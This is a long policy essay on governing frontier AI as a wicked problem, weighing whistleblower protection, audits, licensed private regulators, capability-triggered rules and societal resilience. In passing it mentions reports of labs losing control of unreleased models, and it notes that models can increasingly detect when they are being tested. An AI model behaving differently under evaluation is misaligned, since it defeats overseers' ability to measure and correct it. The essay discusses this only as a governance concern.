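Legal protection for whistleblowers could help with all three obstacles. Regulators would hear about dangerous tests and accidents sooner. Companies would have more reason to believe a rival's promise to be careful, since the rival's employees could safely report a breach. If the protection also covered government staff, misusing a model would be riskier for officials. In its September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation cited several whistleblower accounts from the summer and accused companies of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Whistleblower protection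 also has some bipartisan history. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists it among the measures in the June draft from which FRONTIER grew.

A sincere whistleblower can be wrong or reveal a method that helps attackers, which is a good reason to let employees report to a regulator or a legislative committee without going to the press. Legal protection for whistleblowers also works better in some places than in others. Employees of a secret national project would risk prosecution, and American promises would become easier to check than Chinese ones.

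Outside audits can reduce uncertainty and reassure competitors if auditors are careful about what they disclose. An auditor can confirm that a company kept to a limit without publishing test scores that would show rivals how close the race is. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supported independent monitors inside the companies and wanted the law to require them everywhere.

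Audits reduce distrust less if the company picks and pays the auditor, or if the auditor reports only to the president. California may offer some evidence on how to arrange audits. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) considers how the state implements the law important for the rest of the country and abroad.

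Faster patching causes the least conflict. It reduces the damage from hackers whether or not anyone has predicted what the next model can do, and patching one country's power grid does not threaten another country's. It also gives officials almost no power over what people say or build. Officials could still undermine trust by asking companies to report software flaws and then keeping some secret to use in their own attacks, so a law that required prompt disclosure to the software's maker would help. However, patching does little to slow the race between companies and does not protect people from a new disease.

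## Ways to govern without a final solution

Whistleblower protection, outside audits and faster patching would each leave part of the problem unsolved. Policy scholars have argued for decades about what a government should attempt when it cannot fully solve a problem.

### Coping, taming and solving

*Coping, taming or solving* (Daviter, 2017) distinguishes three strategies for wicked problems. Solving means addressing the whole problem at once, usually by involving all stakeholders in the decision or putting all the relevant agencies under central control. Taming means reducing the problem to a part that an existing agency or group of experts can manage. Coping means accepting that the problem will remain unsettled, letting several bodies work on parts of it from different points of view, and correcting mistakes as they appear.

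| Strategy | An AI example | Reasonable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solving** | One agency in charge of everything to do with AI | Nobody can separate the parts, as with a new road and the homes in its path | Overloaded officials or endless negotiation |
| **Taming** | A classifier that blocks one known way around a model's safeguards | One piece really is separable and speed matters | The rest of the problem grows unnoticed |
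| **Coping** | Security updates and short-term limits on access | Mistakes show up quickly and people can repair them | A single mistake does permanent harm |

Daviter complains that many scholars call wicked problems unsolvable but recommend strategies that make sense only for solvable ones. After the September 11 attacks, for example, the United States moved much of its crisis administration into a single Department of Homeland Security. Studies that Daviter reviews found that the department's focus on terrorism drew staff and attention away from other emergencies and left the country less prepared. A single AI agency could make the same mistake if it focused on cyberattacks after a series of them and neglected biological threats.

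A tamed problem is easier to manage, but taming can mislead the people who do it. Churchman warned that a tamed problem "no longer shows its teeth before it bites". When governments handed drug use to the police, officers could count arrests, but more arrests did not show that the problem was shrinking, and mass imprisonment did harm of its own.

Officials who cope don't need to agree on a final goal. For example, they can agree that hospitals should not lose their records without agreeing on what AI is for. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky judged policies largely by how quickly and easily people could find and correct errors. Coping works fairly well for cyberattacks by that standard, since British officials noticed the autumn's rise in attacks within about two months and many victims can restore their systems, but it works badly for biology, where the first error could be an epidemic.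 Daviter accepts that gradual adjustment may be unwise where the harm is irreversible, and recommends no single strategy for all wicked problems. A government could reasonably cope with software flaws while strictly limiting the few biological tools that experts consider most dangerous.

### Planning as argument

Rittel and Webber proposed to treat planning as an argument among the people it affects, rather than have experts design a solution and then present it to the public. The participants would gradually form a picture of both the problem and the solution by criticizing one another's judgments. In 1970, Rittel and Werner Kunz had described a system for recording such arguments, including each question, the positions people took on it and the reasons for and against each. Such a record for the June order against Anthropic would have shown whether anyone had asked how the company could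 check its users' nationality.

The evidence that wider participation improves decisions is mixed. Sweden gave local bodies and interest groups more say in managing its large predators, hoping to build trust and a shared view of the problem. Researchers whom Daviter cites found that the quality of the discussion got worse. Discussions about AI have further problems, because companies and governments keep much of the evidence secret and many of the people affected live in countries that have no say.

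Rittel and Webber also warned against relying on small improvements. Their example was an office that computerizes its paperwork. The work becomes cheaper and easier, but the machines are built around the office's existing structure, so reorganizing it costs more. Similarly, if regulators spent years perfecting a system for checking what chatbots tell the public, companies and officials would have invested heavily in it and might resist shifting their focus to how developers use unreleased models internally.

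### Measures that are hard to reverse

If small steps can entrench a bad arrangement, they might also entrench a good one. Levin and colleagues suggest asking three questions about any proposed measure:

1. What would make it hard to reverse as soon as it starts?
2. What would strengthen support over time among the people it covers first?
3. What would bring in new supporters without driving away the original ones?

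Good answers to the second and third questions are essential, while a good answer to the first is useful but only gains time. Levin and colleagues are skeptical of sweeping reforms that require everyone to change at once, because these usually fail to pass or cause a shock that derails them.

British Columbia's carbon tax shows how the method works. The Canadian province introduced the tax in July 2008 at 10 dollars per tonne, with planned increases of 5 dollars a year. The province used the revenue to cut other taxes, which helped win over businesses. It shared some of the money with towns and school boards that had promised to become carbon neutral, so they would lose income if a later government repealed the tax.

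The tax survived a 2009 election in which the main opposition party promised to abolish it. In 2017 a new government dropped the rule that all the revenue had to fund tax cuts, and in April 2025 the province ended the tax for consumers. Dropping that rule may have reduced support for the tax, but Canada's federal government ended its own consumer carbon charge on the same day, so national politics clearly mattered too. The design had kept the tax in place for almost 17 years.

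An AI equivalent might be a law requiring audits of the largest developers. Audit firms would hire and train staff, universities would start courses, and insurers would rely on the results, so all of them would have reason to defend the law. Developers that had paid for audits would want their rivals to face the same expense, which would help legislators extend the law to more companies. Safety campaigners would support the extension for a different reason. Levin and colleagues think building such a mixed coalition may at first matter as much as the content of the rules, though they also warn against locking in low standards.

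Lock-in is much less clearly wise for AI than for climate policy. Climate officials knew that emissions had to fall, but AI officials don't know whether they will want models to be more open or more closed in ten years. Lock-in also preserves mistakes. In the 1930s, American officials exempted prepaid hospital plans from tax. Membership in the Blue Cross plans grew from 600,000 in 1937 to more than 15 million in 1945, and employers, doctors and insurers built their businesses around private coverage. This made a universal public system harder to introduce each year, although nobody had planned that.

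A partial answer is to make the checking permanent and the details easy to change. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does some of this by directing a state department to recommend updates every year, taking account of new technology and international standards (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). A legislature could also make audits and incident reports hard to abolish, while letting any power to stop a model expire unless legislators renewed it. That would be safer under a government its citizens distrusted, since bad officials would face lasting checks without having lasting powers. Even so, the audit industry could end up defending audits that no longer found problems.

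### Many overlapping authorities

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, doubted that a large problem always needs one large authority. In the 1970s, American reformers wanted to merge small police departments into a few big ones. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighborhoods and found that small and medium-sized ones generally patrolled the streets as well as or better than large ones. Large organizations were better at running crime laboratories. She later argued that cities and regions should not wait for a global treaty before acting on climate change, because they could try different policies and learn from one another.

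Overlap makes lock-in less risky, since a country that has entrenched a poor rule can at least see better ones working elsewhere. It also eases distrust, because no single officeholder controls every decision. British and American testers separately examined GLM-5.2 and reached similar conclusions about its cyber abilities. If politicians had pressured one institute to change its findings, the other's results would have revealed the discrepancy.

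The best-known successes Ostrom studied were fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, and one of her principles was that users must be able to keep outsiders out. Levin and colleagues call it a "tragic mistake" to apply that principle to a super wicked problem, which has to involve everyone. Even many careful governments together cannot recall a model once a developer has published its weights in another country. Companies may also move to wherever the rules are weakest. Having many authorities helps with testing models and reporting accidents, but it cannot replace a common limit on the most dangerous work.

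### Looking for undefined problems

Regulators usually begin with a problem that somebody has already described. Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas argue in *Solving for X?* (2021) that this is necessary but insufficient for AI, and that researchers should also look for problems nobody has defined yet. They distinguish four levels of governance research, which for models that find software flaws might look like this:

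| Level | What researchers might ask |
|---|---|
| **0. Business as usual** | Can prosecutors use existing laws against hackers? |
| **1. Puzzle-solving** | Who should have access to the models? |
| **2. Finding disruptors** | Could AI overwhelm the agencies themselves, for instance with more reports of flaws than their staff can read? |
| **3. Charting long-term trajectories** | Will a few companies end up guarding everyone's networks, and could anyone then regulate them? |

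Most debate in 2026 was at level 1. Work at the upper levels addresses uncertainty about harm by giving officials longer to prepare. It may also show that a sensible answer at level 1 leads to a bad outcome. For example, if governments always give the newest model to the same few security firms, those firms may become indispensable even if each decision is defensible on its own.

The main weakness of problem-finding is that researchers can imagine far more problems than a government can act on, and most will never happen. Finding problems does not by itself show which ones deserve funding. There is also little evidence yet that it leads to better policy, though it costs much less than most mistakes in AI governance.

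### Licensed private regulators

Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, but if they leave technical standards to the industry, companies make choices that belong to voters. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a division of labor to address both problems. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

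A government would decide what outcome it wanted, then license several private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would design the tests and rules, and companies could switch regulators to reduce costs or disruption. A regulator that attracted customers by being lenient would miss the government's target and could lose its license.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to biological weapons. An expert group would license testing firms only if their methods justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The group would re-examine the firms as models and attacks improved. Other countries could license whichever firms they trusted, so a developer might satisfy several governments with one set of tests even if those governments never agreed on a standard. This would make rules easier to coordinate but would not slow a race between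 states.

The scheme needs enough customers to keep several regulators in business. Hadfield and Clark concede that this would be difficult if only two or three companies were building a type of AI, and the United States has only about five frontier developers. The scheme also needs a government able to supervise the regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and lacked the money and expertise to oversee them properly. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

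*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that met a private regulator's standards, with a yearly audit, would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. If a regulator ignored violations, the government could revoke its license, and every company it had certified would lose protection at once. This risk would give careful companies a reason to avoid lenient regulators, which might otherwise attract everyone.

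But the penalty may be too severe to use. Suppose one regulator had certified three of the five frontier developers. Revoking the regulator's license because of one developer's misconduct would expose the other two to lawsuits as well, so officials might choose not to do it. The scheme would also leave some victims uncompensated. A hospital attacked with a certified model could not sue the developer for the hacker's misuse, and hackers rarely pay damages. Ball suggests lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

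Private testing has worked reasonably well for some ordinary dangers. Since 1988 the US workplace safety agency has relied on approved private laboratories to certify electrical equipment. Faulty equipment causes visible accidents that help expose a careless laboratory, but a rare AI catastrophe would expose careless testing too late.

American states have begun trying the idea for AI. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other bill creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. A California State Assembly analysis, written before SB 813 became law, describes a commission that would publish both minimum standards and more demanding ones based on emerging best practice. Fathom (2026) welcomed a Virginia law ordering a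 study of independent verifiers and reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program. Fathom sponsored SB 813, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. These measures are too new to show whether verifiers find dangers that companies miss.

### Rules triggered by capabilities

A legislature can decide in advance what must happen once a model can do something dangerous. For example, if a model can break into a realistic corporate network without help, a law might require its developer to protect the weights against theft and give defenders the model 60 days before anyone else. People can support the same law whether they expect such models next year or in 2040. It also binds every developer equally and leaves officials less room to punish a company they dislike.

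Many existing laws use thresholds based on how a developer built a model, such as the computing power used to train it. Ball points out that reasoning models, which developers improve through extensive later training, fell below many of these thresholds even though they were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold also covers smaller and smaller companies as technology improves. Thresholds based on capability avoid the first problem, but only if the tests are good, and models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Ball would prefer to regulate the companies themselves, and to cover the models they use only internally.

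Developers have written voluntary rules of this kind since 2023. In May 2025, Anthropic's rule led it to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before the evidence was conclusive, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological and similar weapons. But shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some kinds of theft by insiders. A company that writes its own rule can loosen it as the time to comply approaches, so the legislature would have to control the rule.

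Stock exchanges have used automatic triggers for decades. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls by 7 percent, and they did so four times in March 2020. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 but suspended it within days, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped. AI developers might likewise rush to release a model before a rule took effect, or tune it to score just below the threshold. A model's ability to help a terrorist is also much harder to measure than a share price.

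### Societal resilience

All the proposals so far try to control models or the companies that build them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. They therefore want governments to reform institutions as well as regulate developers.

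*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response and carry it out. The responses can avoid harm, defend against it or remedy it afterward. To protect a hospital from hackers, police can pursue people who sell hacking services, technicians can install patches, and staff can keep backups and practice working with paper records. These measures would help even if someone stole a closed model or stripped the safeguards from an open one. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* treats that possibility as a main reason to prepare.

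Bangladesh's experience with cyclones is strong evidence that resilience can work when nobody can remove the danger. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people. The country then built shelters and warning systems and trained volunteers to evacuate people. Cyclone Sidr, which was at least as strong, killed about 3,400 in 2007. For AI, the best evidence is the British finding that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks officials had seen.

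Resilience measures such as faster patching do not depend on forecasts and give officials little new power. They also make losing a race less harmful, since a country with secure networks has less to fear from a rival's models. But preparation takes years, and a model can spread within hours. Relying on resilience also moves costs from developers to everyone else, unless the government pays or taxes the developers. A small clinic, for example, cannot afford a bank's security staff. Resilience is weakest against a very contagious engineered disease, although better ventilation and faster vaccine production would reduce deaths.

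### Does calling a problem wicked excuse delay?

Calling AI governance a wicked problem can make failure sound inevitable. Critics are right to worry that a minister could use the label, order another consultation and do nothing else.

By Rittel and Webber's account, the minister is also responsible for the consequences of waiting. Waiting is a choice with lasting effects, since companies keep releasing models and hospitals keep getting hacked in the meantime. Many of the tasks within the problem are also tame. People can repair a known flaw or require companies to report accidents without first settling the future of superintelligence.

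The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can start regulating before they have a complete answer. They signed it in September 1987, while scientists were still establishing what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. As evidence and substitutes improved, governments tightened it in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Limits on trade with countries outside the agreement encouraged more of them to join. AI is harder to govern because developers have no harmless substitute to sell, but governments can still start with a modest limit and schedule reviews without one.

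A government that is coping should be able to name its next step, who will check the results and when it will reconsider. The European Commission partly met this test when it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because it gave a reason and new dates. It would have done better to require companies that use AI to screen job applicants to report serious errors during the delay, which they could have done without the missing technical standards.
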